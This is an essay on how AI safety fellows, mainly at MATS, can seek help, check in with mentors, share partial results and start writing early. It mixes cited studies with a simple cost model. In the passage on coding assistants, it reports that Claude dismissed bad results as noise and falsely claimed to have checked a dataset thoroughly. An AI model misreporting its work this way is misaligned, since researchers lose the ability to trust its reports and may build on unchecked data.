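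Askers may also misjudge how willing people are to help. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask*, Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (2008) found that people underestimated how likely others were to agree to a direct request, by as much as half. Askers focused on the trouble of saying yes and overlooked the awkwardness of saying no. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley (2022) studied 2,118 American adults through imagined scenarios, recalled experiences and live encounters. People who needed help underestimated how willing others were to give it and how good helpers would feel, and overestimated the inconvenience to helpers.

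Neither paper measured what helpers thought of the asker's ability. A helper can be glad to help and still conclude that the asker isn't capable enough. If people agree partly because refusing is awkward, their agreement is also poor evidence that the request was welcome. But the results fit Ethan Perez's experience that collaborators book too few meetings with him. Newcomers' fear of being a nuisance seems more exaggerated than their fear of being judged.

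### The mentor as helper and judge

In most of these studies, the opinion of the person asked had little consequence for the asker. At MATS, the mentor's endorsement counts towards the extension and their reference counts towards a job. The sociable fellow from the January to March 2026 cohort advises others not to look for work during the main phase. The fellow argues that, unless they are already fairly established, working on the project to earn a good reference is far more valuable than spending the time on applications. A mentor's recommendation also helps more than an application through a company's website.

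A newcomer who takes this advice seriously has reasonable arguments for hiding weak work. In the 1992 study, asking helped only people with a superior record, and a newcomer has hardly any record. A mentor may see a fellow for only an hour a week, so ten minutes on a basic misunderstanding makes up a sixth of that week's evidence. The halo effect that MATS suspects could then lower the fellow's other ratings, and employers are wary of people who need close supervision. If the fellow finds a bug and fixes it within a day, keeping it from the mentor does the research no harm.

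I think this case for holding back is sound only for small problems. The penalty for average performers in the vignette study was tiny, at 0.03 points on potential and 0.12 on personal qualities, but a fellow who loses several weeks to a mistake will have a thinner project for the mentor to describe in a reference. A serious flaw also tends to come out eventually, when it reflects worse on the fellow than it would have in week four. Most extension applicants succeed, and the mentor's view isn't the only one that counts, so one clumsy question is unlikely to decide the outcome.

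Perez and the mentors interviewed about the 2022 cohorts also spoke well of people who ask for help. I wouldn't give this much weight, because mentors might sincerely want questions and still rate people slightly lower for asking them.

The argument for disclosing problems gets weaker towards the end of a programme. A fellow might notice in week eleven that a boring explanation could account for the main result. If the fellow keeps quiet, the presentation goes well, the mentor writes a warm reference, and the flaw may not surface for months, if anyone ever checks. If the fellow speaks up, there is no time to run the missing experiment. Hiding the problem could then be in the fellow's interest, at the expense of everyone who later relies on the result. Calling this a lack of confidence would be a bit unfair, and encouragement won't fix it.

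Research managers can help fellows without being their main evaluators, since they don't write the reference that matters most. But they also talk to the mentors, and a cautious fellow may wonder how much the managers pass on. A later section covers other ways to make asking questions easier.

A comparison of how often fellows ask for help and how their mentors later rate them, adjusted for the fellows' initial ability, would settle much of this. MATS already collects the ratings, but I know of no programme that has published such a comparison.

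### Reasons that have little to do with standing

People can also fail to ask because they don't realise there is anything to ask about. In Ashford and Cummings's terms, the expected gain looks like zero. The 2026 fellow had trouble running enough experiments and began leaving them to run overnight. The fellow realised only later that using 32 GPUs (the chips that run the experiments) for half an hour costs about as much as using two for eight hours, and MATS was paying. Another fellow could have pointed this out in a sentence. But each new routine seemed fast enough until the 2026 fellow found a better one, so there was never an obvious moment to ask.

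AI coding assistants can make problems harder to notice. In early 2026, the same fellow found that Claude, which wrote most of the code, would dismiss bad results as noise and claim to have checked a dataset thoroughly after barely looking at it. A newcomer who believes that claim has no reason to ask their mentor about the dataset. Newer models may be better.

Others know they are stuck but can't turn it into a question. "My results look weird" is hard to send to a busy person, and working out what is weird may be most of the problem. Effort matters most in these cases, because it can take an hour to reduce a tangled experiment to one plot and two sentences. Some fellows also don't know which questions are allowed, like the junior fellows in the 2024 extension who weren't sure what research managers were for.

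Some newcomers want to solve the problem themselves. They may enjoy it, or think they will learn more that way, and sometimes they'll be right. But this is also a comfortable explanation for someone who is afraid to ask, and I'm not sure people can always tell which reason is theirs.

In 1978, Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes described the "impostor phenomenon" after working with more than 150 successful women who believed they had fooled everyone about their ability. Someone who feels this way may fear that any question will expose them. Getting into a selective fellowship doesn't necessarily help, since they can attribute it to a selection mistake, and they now have more to lose. Ezra, the psychotherapist's example of a fellow who hides his questions from his supervisor, fits this description.

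Impostor feelings can also make help seem undeserved. The 2026 fellow felt guilty about the operations staff's help but kept asking for it. Many people with impostor feelings presumably keep asking too.

Surveys of employees give only weak support to the idea that self-doubt stops people from asking for feedback. Anseel and colleagues found practically no correlation between self-esteem and feedback-seeking (0.04, from four studies) and a somewhat stronger one for confidence in doing the specific task (0.21, from five). Perhaps general self-doubt leads some people to hide and others to seek reassurance, and the two effects cancel out. None of these studies measured impostor feelings as such, and office workers may differ from people who have just been chosen over hundreds of other applicants.

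People with impostor feelings may also misjudge which results apply to them. If asking improves the reputation of strong performers and does nothing for average ones, a fellow who believes they are average will see little point in asking. But their mentor, who picked them from a long list, may well consider them a strong performer. Ashford and Northcraft called this the "fundamental feedback error," in which capable people try to protect their reputation by not asking, though asking would have improved it.

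## Frequent check-ins and written updates

With scheduled check-ins, newcomers don't have to decide whether to ask for help or feedback. They reveal little about their confidence by attending a meeting that everyone attends, or by filling in the "blockers" line of a note that everyone writes. In the experiment where students asked for less information in front of observers, each student chose whether to ask. Required check-ins or updates might avoid some of that reluctance, but the researchers didn't test them.

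### Perez's default norms

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez sets out the rules he uses on most projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He wrote them mainly for junior collaborators and recommends them to new mentors as a reasonable default.

Each project has its own Slack channel, where everyone posts everything about it. After each full day of work, the newcomer writes a short update with three parts. "Last" covers what they did and how it went, "next" covers what they plan to do, and "blockers" covers whatever is slowing them down, including fears and doubts. In the invented project from the first section, the fellow might write that the probe identifies the topic 94% of the time, that the next step is a second dataset, and that they aren't sure what to compare 94% with. A mentor who skims this can reply "try it on the last word of the message" and save the fellow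 a week of work.

Perez doesn't promise to reply to the updates, but he reads them to see whether someone is spending time on the wrong thing or is more stuck than he expected. Without them, the weekly meeting would be his main chance to help. He also asks people to include the full context of an experiment, because he works on many projects and forgets the details. One or two missing details can make a result impossible to interpret, and he may not see the clarification for another 12 hours or more.

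At the weekly meeting, the people running the experiments present slides with their plots and tables, and bring a list of questions, a ranked list of next steps, and a rough idea of how long to spend on each point. Perez estimates that planning the agenda takes five or ten minutes, or up to an hour if there is a lot to explain. He wants a ranked list even from people who are unsure what to do, because it is easier for others to rank proposals than to invent them. A newcomer who proposes a bad next step instead of saying "I don't know what to do next" also shows the mentor how they are thinking.

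Every four weeks, each person books a free-form one-to-one with Perez, even if they have nothing to discuss. He uses it to catch problems that people didn't think to put on an agenda or wouldn't raise in a group. People can also book a call whenever they like, though he complains that they do this too rarely. Those working full-time on a project should meet their collaborators without him at least once a week.

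Perez is flexible about most of this. People can post less often later in a project if daily updates become too much, and he doesn't mind much if someone would rather not post them. Experienced collaborators, for example people with two or more first-author machine-learning papers, can work more independently. With senior people, he is happy to rely on weekly meetings and occasional messages.

This arrangement probably takes a newcomer about four hours a week: an hour for the five updates, an hour for the main meeting, up to an hour to prepare for it, an hour with collaborators and a few minutes towards the monthly one-to-one. That is a tenth of a 40-hour week, so it needs to prevent a fair amount of wasted work to justify the time.

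Daily updates suit Perez's kind of research. He advises people to keep routine experiments under about 16 hours so that they can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and start the next by evening, which gives them something new to report each day. Daily updates would be less useful to someone trying to prove a theorem, who may have nothing to report for a week.

### Weekly meetings elsewhere

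In his guide for newcomers to interpretability, Neel Nanda recalls being very surprised by the effect of a weekly check-in when he first supervised people. This is one mentor's impression, but he has supervised many people and has no obvious reason to overstate the benefit. He says mentors also provide pressure to drop a direction that isn't working, which he calls extremely valuable. This pressure helps because a researcher who has spent three weeks on an idea often can't see it as an outsider would.

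As a substitute for a mentor, Nanda suggests that people who have finished a few mini-projects work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they decide whether to continue or pivot, and they pivot unless the project feels truly promising. This gives them a deadline for the decision, but they still have to judge their own work and may keep overlooking the same problem, such as a missing control.

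The streams on MATS's Summer 2026 page supplement the weekly hour with the mentor in different ways. In one agent-foundations stream, each fellow has an hour alone with the mentor and the group meets for another two. In the largest stream, which mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations share, some project teams hold a daily stand-up (a brief meeting where each person reports what they are doing) without a mentor. In the AI control stream, the fellow and mentor go through the fellow's research log during the weekly hour, so the mentor sees a running record as well as the highlights the fellow selects.

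MATS also runs check-ins with its research managers, and these began as an experiment with Perez. MATS had previously offered "Scholar Support", optional coaching on matters such as time management and planning. According to its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, a staff member began holding compulsory weekly meetings with each of Perez's fellows in late 2023. The staff member asked about the project's progress, its main bottlenecks, how much computing power the fellow needed, and any feedback for Perez, then condensed the answers into a weekly report for him.

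Perez said the notes from these meetings added "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins, and wished they had started sooner. His praise shows that the notes gave him useful information, but not that they improved the fellows' research. It also suggests that fellows were telling the research manager things that hadn't reached Perez through Slack or the group meeting.

### What silence costs

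A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often to check in, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured how often newcomers take wrong turns.

Suppose a check-in happens every T working hours and takes c hours of the newcomer's time. The newcomer makes wrong turns at random, at a rate of λ per hour. After a wrong turn, all their work is wasted until the next check-in, when the mentor always spots the problem.

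Over an interval of T hours, the chance of a wrong turn is about λT. On average it happens halfway through and wastes T/2 hours. The expected waste is therefore λT²/2 per interval, or λT/2 per hour worked. The checks themselves cost c/T per hour. The total loss is about

c/T + λT/2

per hour. Frequent checks raise the first term and rare checks raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2c/λ).

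Suppose a newcomer takes one wrong turn every 160 working hours, about one a month, and each check takes 1.25 hours, including an hour's meeting and fifteen minutes of preparation. The best interval between checks is then √(2 × 1.25 × 160) = 20 working hours, or twice a week.

The approximation overstates the waste when intervals are long, because it counts the same hours more than once when one wrong turn follows another. The exact loss per hour is c/T + 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), and the table uses that or its equivalent. Daily notes take 0.2 hours each, and the calculation treats each note as a new chance for the reader to notice the problem.

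| Arrangement | Hours lost per 40-hour week |
|---|---|
| Meeting every 20 hours | 4.9 |
| Weekly meeting | 5.9 |
| Monthly meeting | 15.0 |
| Weekly meeting, but the problem comes out only half the time | 12.3 |
| Daily notes alone, every wrong turn spotted | 2.0 |
| Daily notes alone, each reveals the problem half the time | 3.8 |
| Daily notes alone, each reveals it one time in four | 7.0 |
| Weekly meeting plus daily notes that reveal it one time in four | 5.4 |

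(The simpler approximation gives 8 hours instead of 7 for notes that work one time in four.)

Meeting twice a week instead of once saves only an hour, so a mentor needn't choose the interval precisely. Meeting monthly is far worse and would lose 180 hours, or four and a half weeks, over a twelve-week fellowship. The best interval also changes slowly with the assumptions. If wrong turns were twice as common, it would fall from 20 hours to about 14.

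How openly a newcomer discloses problems matters more than the number of meetings. A fellow who attends every weekly meeting but discloses a problem only half the time loses about 12 hours a week, twice as much as one who always discloses it. A second weekly meeting recovers only part of that time if the fellow keeps hiding problems. This is a reason to ask for all the plots before asking for more meetings. The control stream comes close to asking for all the plots when it reviews the research log.

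Splitting the same hour into two half-hour meetings a week also helps. With fifteen minutes of preparation for each, the loss falls to about 3.9 hours without using more of the mentor's time. The biosecurity mentor at MATS who offers half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays does roughly this. The gain would shrink if a mentor needed ten minutes at the start of each meeting to remember the project.

Some assumptions make checks look better than they are. Work after a wrong turn is rarely a total loss, since the code may be reusable and newcomers learn from mistakes. Mentors also send people in the wrong direction, and constant contact may do harm, which a later section covers. A mentor who can't see a flaw in Monday's note probably won't see it in Tuesday's, so treating each note as a new chance to catch it overstates the benefit of frequent notes.

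Sometimes the reader of an update doesn't know enough to spot the problem. During the 2024 extension, new fellows were building on a former fellow's research without knowing it, even though they were receiving regular research management. MATS estimates that introducing them early could have saved several weeks. People at a check-in can catch duplicated work only if one of them knows about the earlier project, which MATS thinks is feasible when the same manager handled both projects but difficult across whole cohorts.

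### What the evidence shows

The best figures from AI safety are in MATS's survey of the same winter cohort, after MATS had extended research management to most streams. Of the 56 fellows who answered, 92% had met a research manager at least once. On average, they estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 14% (median 10%) and given them 21 more productive hours over ten weeks (median 10). Mentors reported a similar gain in accomplishments (12% on average) and 8.9 extra hours of their own.

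There was no control group. MATS asked fellows to imagine the same ten weeks without a research manager, which is hard to do, and people tend to give generous ratings to staff who have been kind to them. The answers also seem inconsistent. MATS describes the two questions as functionally similar, but 21 hours is about 5% of a 400-hour programme, and the same fellows reported 14%. Both could be right if research managers mostly helped fellows choose better work, so that each hour achieved more, but it seems more likely that the fellows were guessing.

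MATS's earlier coaching service allows a crude comparison. In summer 2023, when coaching was optional, MATS found that 49 of 60 fellows used it at least once. On average, they reported 22 extra productive hours and rated their likelihood of recommending the service at 7.9 out of 10. For research management in the winter, the averages were 21 hours and 7.9. The change to research-focused check-ins therefore made no visible difference to fellows' ratings, even though the winter programme was two weeks longer. The cohorts were different, and MATS made the change partly to keep mentors informed, which fellows' ratings would not capture. But any claim that the new format was a large improvement has to rely on mentors' reports.

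One fellow found it useful to recap each week's achievements and next steps in the meetings. Another said the research manager encouraged them to do things they had been putting off, then checked that they had done them. Both benefited partly from having to report on their week, whether or not the research manager knew anything about the subject.

Evidence from other fields may not transfer to AI safety, and most of it is no better controlled. In 2010, Michael Hicks and Jeffrey Foster, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, described a system called SCORE. They had been meeting each doctoral student in a fixed slot once or twice a week. This became unworkable as their group grew, so they borrowed a method from software teams. The whole group met for 15 minutes several times a week, and each person reported what they had done, what was in the way and what they would do next. They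 held longer research meetings only when somebody needed one.

Hicks and Foster found that this worked well for them, but they designed the system and ran the group, and they had no comparison group. The design does address one weakness of Perez's open calendar, which is that meetings on demand depend on someone noticing that one is needed. With a short report every other day, both the student and the supervisor can notice.

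Haoqi Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern University tried something similar with more students and published the results in 2017. In their Agile Research Studios, one faculty member supervised about 20 students, many of them undergraduates, who planned their work in short sprints and got much of their help from one another. The pilot is evidence that one mentor can keep track of that many beginners if peers share the work. Like the previous pilot, it had no control group, so it can't show that the students learned more than they would have in ordinary weekly meetings.

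Doctoral supervision should offer the best evidence on frequent check-ins, because students meet their supervisors for years, and at very different rates. But researchers there have mostly relied on surveys that compare how often students meet their supervisors with how satisfied they are or how far they have progressed. These correlations are hard to interpret. Conscientious supervisors may meet students often and also give better advice, which would exaggerate the benefit of meetings. Students in trouble may also get extra meetings, which would hide the benefit.

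None of these sources is a controlled test of how often a newcomer should check in. The case for frequent check-ins rests on mentors' testimony, fellows' guesses, and a calculation whose main input is invented. A programme the size of MATS could run a controlled test with fairly little effort. It could randomly assign half its streams to write daily notes during the main phase, then ask everyone at the end how many weeks of work they had thrown away and when they first learned that something was wrong.

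### Mentor time and unread notes

The calculation above ignored the mentor's time, which is scarcer than the fellow's. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors told MATS that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. Among people in the same survey who reported extra productive hours, the value they put on research management works out at roughly $690 an hour for the average mentor and $160 for fellows. If an hour of the mentor's time is worth 4.3 hours of the fellow's, a one-hour meeting uses the equivalent of about 5.6 fellow-hours, and the best interval between meetings rises from 20 hours to about 42.

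This is almost exactly the weekly meeting that most programmes already offer. The match is partly luck, since the prices and the rate of wrong turns are both rough estimates. But it suggests that mentors can reasonably decline to meet twice a week, and that any extra contact should come from cheaper sources.

Written notes let fellows check in often without taking much of a mentor's time. If a mentor spends two minutes on each note, daily notes from four fellows take 40 minutes per five-day week. Group meetings also save mentor time, because several fellows share the same hour. At a daily stand-up, peers can catch bugs and ask obvious questions, though they are less likely than a mentor to know whether earlier work has already answered the research question.

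Research managers also take over part of the mentor's work. *About my Job*, by a research manager who worked for MATS in London in 2025, describes meeting each fellow for half an hour in a typical week to review progress, challenge plans, set goals and prepare for the mentor, plus spending about an hour on follow-up such as commenting on drafts. *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, by another member of staff, describes the same division of work, with the research manager handling nearly everything except the research itself. When MATS asked mentors about this help, 57% said they probably would not have given it themselves otherwise.

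Research managers can't fully substitute for mentors. In the winter survey, 40% of mentors with a research manager thought that manager could use more research experience. The London manager argues that detailed technical knowledge often isn't necessary, because asking a fellow about priorities and uncertainties can help even when they discuss the project in the abstract. That seems right for a fellow who is trying to do six things at once, but such questions would probably not have caught the missing control in the probe experiment.

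When research managers write the reports, fellows get less practice at keeping their mentors informed. A commenter on MATS's retrospective called this an important skill and suggested that research managers gradually stop writing the reports and help fellows write their own. A MATS staff member agreed about the skill but was reluctant to spend much of the main phase on it because fellows were already very short of time. As a compromise, one research manager had fellows edit the reports before they went to Perez.

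Notes that nobody reads are a more serious problem. If no reader spots anything, five notes a week add an hour to the 5.9 hours lost under weekly meetings. On the same assumptions as before, daily notes alongside a weekly meeting save as much time as they take once each has about a one-in-six chance of revealing a wrong turn. A mentor who skims the notes should manage that, but one who stops opening the channel in week three won't.

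Writing updates might still help the writer. A fellow who has to fill in "next" may notice that there is no good reason to run the next experiment. That would count towards the one in six, though nobody has measured how often it happens. A private research log would have the same benefit.

Newcomers may also misread a mentor's silence. Perez warns people that he may not reply to their notes, but a newcomer could still take no reply as approval of the plan, or as disapproval, like the writer in an earlier section who took a lack of praise as a bad sign. Perez asks people to tag him when they want his opinion, which separates questions from routine reports. Mentors who can't read every note would do better to say which days they read them than to let fellows guess.

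### Surveillance and performed progress

Junior researchers can feel watched when they send daily updates to the person who will write their reference. Perez's project channel makes these updates more public, because collaborators see the blockers too. If fellows share the reluctance that students showed in front of observers who were evaluating them, some will leave "blockers" empty or write something harmless, such as a slow download.

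Compulsion may have the opposite effect, because people who ask for help stand out when asking is voluntary. If everyone has to list a blocker each day, listing one reveals little, and leaving the line empty might even look odd. This is the best argument for making the exchange routine, but it is a guess about how people would react, and a drop from 92% in an optional scheme would not test it.

Research managers have a similar difficulty. MATS says it has them partly because fellows may hide problems from mentors who evaluate them. One fellow valued having someone they could "safely talk with" about confusions. But a mentor valued getting updates from someone else, as a check on anything the fellow wasn't saying directly. These benefits conflict because fellows may confide less in a manager who reports to their mentor.

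When MATS planned the service, it said managers would summarise information for mentors with the fellow's consent, and the London manager describes removing anything sensitive from meeting notes before sharing them. Letting fellows edit the report protects them further, because they can see exactly what the mentor will read. MATS also employs a community manager for emotional support and personal matters, and tries to keep that role separate from evaluation where appropriate. Telling fellows on the first day what goes to the mentor would take a few minutes and would probably help more than a general assurance of confidentiality.

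Regular reports may also encourage people to make their progress look greater than it is. Perez's criteria for a successful collaborator create some pressure to do this. He gives implementation speed 45% of the weight, and says that someone is doing really well when an hour's meeting is too short to cover all their results. A newcomer who reads this has a reason to make ten easy plots for the next meeting instead of spending a day on one confusing plot that might show the project won't work.

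Perez pushes against this. He tells people that every experiment is a win if they learn from it, even when it fails, and he counts fears and doubts among the blockers. Nanda similarly says he thinks well of people who publish nuanced negative results and poorly of those who pretend their results are better than they are. Whether newcomers believe this presumably depends on what happens the first time they report a failure.

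The person running the check-in can also be too encouraging. The London manager finds it hard to push back on fellows, and warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow into uninformative experiments. A fellow could have pleasant half-hour check-ins every week, meet every goal, and still spend two months on a question that didn't need answering.

Daily notes might help more if newcomers recorded one thing they now believe that they didn't believe yesterday, and one result they can't explain, instead of listing completed tasks. Such notes are harder to pad than a task list, and a mentor who reads only one line a day would see the part most likely to contain a mistake. They also let newcomers report their work without inventing an achievement during exploration, when many days produce no finished result.

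## Showing partial results and starting the write-up early

A newcomer can send daily updates and still show nobody a plot until it looks right. Until then, the mentor reads only the newcomer's description of the experiment, which leaves out any problem the newcomer hasn't noticed. Problems in a paper can also go unnoticed when nobody reads a draft until the experiments are over.

### Waiting for a clean result

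People often wait to share work because they misjudge what others expect to see. Yacoby, Girash and Parkes (2023), in *Empowering First-Year Computer Science Ph.D. Students to Create a Culture*, surveyed doctoral students at Harvard who had taken a course on how research works. One student used to contact collaborators only when they had something tangible to show, such as code or a full derivation. Another had put off arranging regular meetings until there was "a result worthy of sharing".

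Nanda describes a similar mistake in his guide for newcomers. People rely on weak evidence to find a positive result because they think nothing else is worth sharing. He disagrees, and says he has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results. But he leads a team at Google DeepMind, and an employer may respond less warmly to a newcomer whose only project found nothing.

A researcher can sensibly spend an hour labeling the axes and rerunning a plot that looks impossible before showing it to a mentor, who will be grateful. Waiting three weeks can waste a lot of work, because any bug in the code also affects every later experiment that uses it. Nanda gives the example of open-source language models, each of which needs conversations in a particular format. The wrong format may make a model only slightly worse, so the newcomer doesn't notice, but it can still corrupt the results.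 Someone who has used the model before might spot the error from a few lines of raw output.

Newcomers also leave out baselines, the simple alternatives a new method has to beat. Experienced researchers do too. Nanda cites RMU, a method for making a model lose particular knowledge. The original paper attributed its success to a meaningful direction in the model's internal state, but later work found that a random direction worked just as well if the researchers pushed hard enough along it. A reader could have asked for that comparison as soon as there was a first result.

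The longer someone keeps testing in search of a positive result, the more likely they are to find one by chance. Suppose a fellow's method does nothing, and they test it in ten independent ways, on different datasets or with different scoring rules. Each test has a 5% chance of passing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with twenty tests it is 64%. Real tests overlap, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. The fellow may sincerely believe in the successful test and bring only that one to the meeting, but a mentor who saw all ten plots would know that one success means little.

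Nanda advises people who are still exploring to be sceptical of any result with a p-value above 0.001, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur more than once in a thousand tries if there were no real effect. At that threshold, ten tests of a useless method have about a 1% chance of producing at least one positive result. He also cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, which succeeded for 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or below and 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Interpretability experiments differ from psychology experiments, so these percentages may not apply to them, but the warning about weak positive results probably does.

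A null result in week three is a reason to change the plan, but by week ten it may leave a fellow with nothing to present at the symposium, which makes it very tempting to keep running tests until one comes out positive.

### A course for first-year doctoral students

The Harvard course, a compulsory seminar for new computer science PhD students, tried to correct these expectations directly. A professor, an administrator and a senior PhD student taught it together for 75 minutes a week through the autumn and spring. Classes usually began with a talk of about 15 minutes. Students then discussed the topic in groups of four or five and recorded their main points in an anonymous shared document. The instructors graded attendance, participation and short written reflections on the reading, to avoid adding much work to a busy first year.

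Seven of the 23 sessions taught skills such as reading papers and giving presentations. The session on talking to collaborators started with two false beliefs, that collaborators remember where the project stands and that they are clever enough to understand a chart without having its axes explained. Students then used a five-step guide to practise explaining a project or hobby to one another under a time limit. Other sessions covered academic culture, and in four of them senior students answered questions without faculty present, about topics such as failed experiments and difficult supervisors.

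Of the 27 students, 25 gave survey answers that the instructors could publish, and 24 of those agreed that the seminar had helped them communicate their weekly progress. Of the 23 who explained how, ten said they had realised how busy their collaborators might be, and now gave context at the start of a meeting, asked explicitly for feedback and summarised the next steps at the end. Some students had also learned that a meeting could be about reading or brainstorming, without any new results.

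This is encouraging but weak evidence. The instructors ran the survey themselves, in class time, and asked students whether they agreed with favourable statements. There was no comparison group, and first-year students would have learned something about meetings without the course. Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence and hope to run a controlled trial. They also found that many students still felt they didn't know their supervisors personally, which discouraged them from asking for help. The next year, they had students take their supervisors to lunch with a set of questions.

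A ten-week fellowship could include the session on collaborators, though not all 23. The advice about context matters especially for unfinished work, because a messy plot with unexplained axes wastes the meeting and may convince the newcomer that showing it was a mistake.

### Logs and highlights

A research log makes it easier to share unfinished work, because the newcomer records everything and doesn't have to decide each time whether a result is good enough. For example, an entry might read: "Probe at layer 12. Expected about 70%, got 94%. Don't trust it. Haven't checked whether some test messages were also in the training set." An entry like this takes a minute to write and lets a reader see why the result might be wrong.

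Nanda recommends keeping a log of findings and a separate "highlights" document of the most interesting ones, which makes it easier to notice connections between them. He also suggests keeping a running list of what the researcher believes to be true, with the experiments behind each belief. The log can be a Slack or Discord channel, where a mentor can see the raw record without asking for it and another fellow might recognise an odd plot. Channels are hard to search after a month, which is one reason to keep the highlights elsewhere.

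A highlights document contains only the results its author liked, so if the mentor reads nothing else, the newcomer is back to showing only the plots that worked. Linking each highlight to its log entry would help, because a reader could then see the nine failed runs next to the successful one. It would also help to follow Nanda's rule for write-ups and include some randomly selected examples alongside the chosen ones.

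A dated log also records whether each result came before or after a hypothesis. A prediction that comes true is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, but after a few weeks people can easily forget which they had. For this reason, Nanda recommends informal pre-registration, where researchers write down what they expect before they run the test.

### Leaving the writing until last

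According to Nanda, people often treat writing as an annoying afterthought, doing the fun parts such as running experiments first and leaving the paper to the last minute. To counter this, he has a rule of starting to write a month before the deadline.

An organiser who gave feedback to fellows at CERI and SERI, two 2022 summer programmes on existential risk, saw a similar problem in research that consisted mostly of reading and arguing. Fellows put off writing by reading more. The organiser thought that starting to write too late was more common among junior researchers than starting too early, and also worse. Researchers who start writing early find out which background they need and can read only that, whereas they might otherwise spend weeks on material that never gets into the paper. One fellow had searched the academic literature at length for a definition that was not central to the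 argument, and the organiser advised making one up next time.

The organiser conceded that extra reading might be best for someone who mainly wants to learn a subject, but added that producing useful work efficiently is also a skill people have to learn. These are one person's impressions from two programmes, reconstructed largely from memory of spoken comments. They are still useful because the organiser saw many drafts at about the same stage and had no stake in any particular writing method.

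### Feedback in stages

A write-up can start as a few sentences. Nanda's method is to compress the project into one to three claims, expand them into a bullet-point outline, and then write the introduction, the figures and finally the full text, stopping to revise at each stage. (He sometimes makes the figures before the introduction.) He finds it much faster and easier to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose, and considers the outline often the best moment for feedback. An engaged mentor can help even earlier, with the claims. The stages let a reader catch different problems:

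| Stage | What the reader gets | Problems a reader can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | One to three sentences | Someone has already answered the question, or nobody needs the answer |
| Outline | Each claim with its evidence | A missing baseline, or evidence that supports only a weaker claim |
| Introduction | About a page | Terms and steps that an outsider can't follow |
| Figures | Plots with captions | Unclear axes, hand-picked examples, differences too small to matter |
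| Full text | The whole draft | Overstated sentences, or too little detail to repeat the experiment |

Suppose a fellow has found a direction in a model's internal state that seems to control flattery, and has written an outline with one main claim:

- **Claim:** shifting the model along this direction reduces flattery better than existing methods do.
- **Evidence:** flattering answers fall from 40% to 22% on 500 test questions.

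The fellow claims the method is "better than existing methods", but the evidence doesn't include any existing method. A mentor can see this in ten seconds, and may suggest adding a sentence to the model's instructions that asks it not to flatter people. The fellow tries this the same afternoon, and flattery falls to 21%, so the original claim no longer holds. But the fellow still has weeks to find out whether the new method helps where instructions fail, or to write an honest paper about why it doesn't. In a full draft with a page of method and three attractive figures, a tired reader could miss that the comparison is absent.

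Governance fellows can use the same stages. The organiser of the 2022 programmes advised one fellow, whose paper was aimed at a particular grantmaker, to contact that grantmaker early and ask which conclusions would be most useful. When another fellow's draft ignored some immediate counterarguments, the organiser suggested spending five minutes listing objections without trying to answer them, since people who answer as they go may stop at the objections they can handle.

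In later stages, researchers need readers from outside the project. Authors overestimate how clear their work is because they have been thinking about it for months, and their mentor may have been thinking about it for nearly as long. Nanda recommends seeking feedback from people who know enough to engage with the research and are willing to be quite negative. He also suggests, half joking, spending about as much time on each of the abstract, the introduction and the figures as on everything else combined, because most readers never get further.

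### Schedules and accountability

A fellow may know that writing should start early and still open the draft each morning, then run another experiment. Guides to academic writing usually suggest a schedule, often with someone to check that the writer keeps to it. Much of their evidence comes from Robert Boice, a psychologist who studied professors with writing difficulties in the 1980s and 1990s. Applying his findings to fellows is an extrapolation, because professors fit writing around teaching, while fellows work full time on one project.

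Boice's best-known experiment, published in 1983, divided 27 academics who had trouble finishing written projects into three groups of nine. The first group agreed to do only essential writing for ten weeks. The other two began by writing only when they felt like it. The second group then had to write in five scheduled sessions a week, whatever their mood. The third group then had the same five sessions with a target of three pages each, and had to pay $15 to an organisation they despised each time they missed the target. Krashen (2002) re-analysed the results in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management*.

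| Condition | Pages per day | New ideas per day | Ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed not to write | 0.1–0.2 | 0.06–0.09 | not calculated |
| Wrote when they felt like it | 0.3–0.4 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.8 |
| Regular sessions | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Regular sessions, target and penalty | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

People who had been writing when they felt like it roughly tripled their output with regular sessions, and had about as many ideas per page as before. Writers facing a penalty produced far more pages, but barely more than the target required, and had about half as many ideas per page. Krashen concluded that regular writing with mild accountability worked best, and suspected that the threat had made writing unpleasant.

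The difference between the middle two rows could decide whether a fellow finishes a draft in time. The main text of a machine-learning conference paper is about nine pages long. At 0.9 pages a day, a first draft takes ten working days, which leaves half of Nanda's month for comments and missing experiments. At 0.3 or 0.4 pages a day, it takes 23 to 30 working days, which is longer than the month. A full-time fellow should write faster than a professor with classes to teach, so these figures are only a rough guide.

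Sword (2016), who had followed Boice's advice for years and recommended it to colleagues, describes serious weaknesses in the experiment in *Write every day!*. Boice started with 42 people and lost 15, including ten from the control group, which had agreed not to write. Nearly all the dropouts blamed the nuisance of keeping records. The participants counted their own pages, which were probably rough drafts, some perhaps handwritten. The penalty group did write 16 times as much as the controls, as is often claimed, but the comparison means almost nothing because the controls had promised not to write.

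Sword and Krashen describe the experiment's middle group differently. Sword says its members wrote only when in the mood, whereas Krashen says they moved on to regular sessions. Boice called the group "noncontingent/sustained", which fits Krashen's account better. If Sword is right, the study never tested a regular schedule without a penalty.

Boice (1989), in *Procrastination, busyness and bingeing*, then tried brief daily sessions with new faculty. By Sword's account, one group carried on as usual for a year, a second wrote for about 30 minutes a day, and a third did the same while Boice dropped in unannounced twice a week. The third group produced more than twice as many pages as the second and more than nine times as many as the first. But Boice had chosen ten chronic procrastinators at his own university, and the results may reflect the visits from an energetic colleague more than the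 schedule. Krashen notes that over the year, output fell among people who wrote regularly without meetings but held steady among those who had them.

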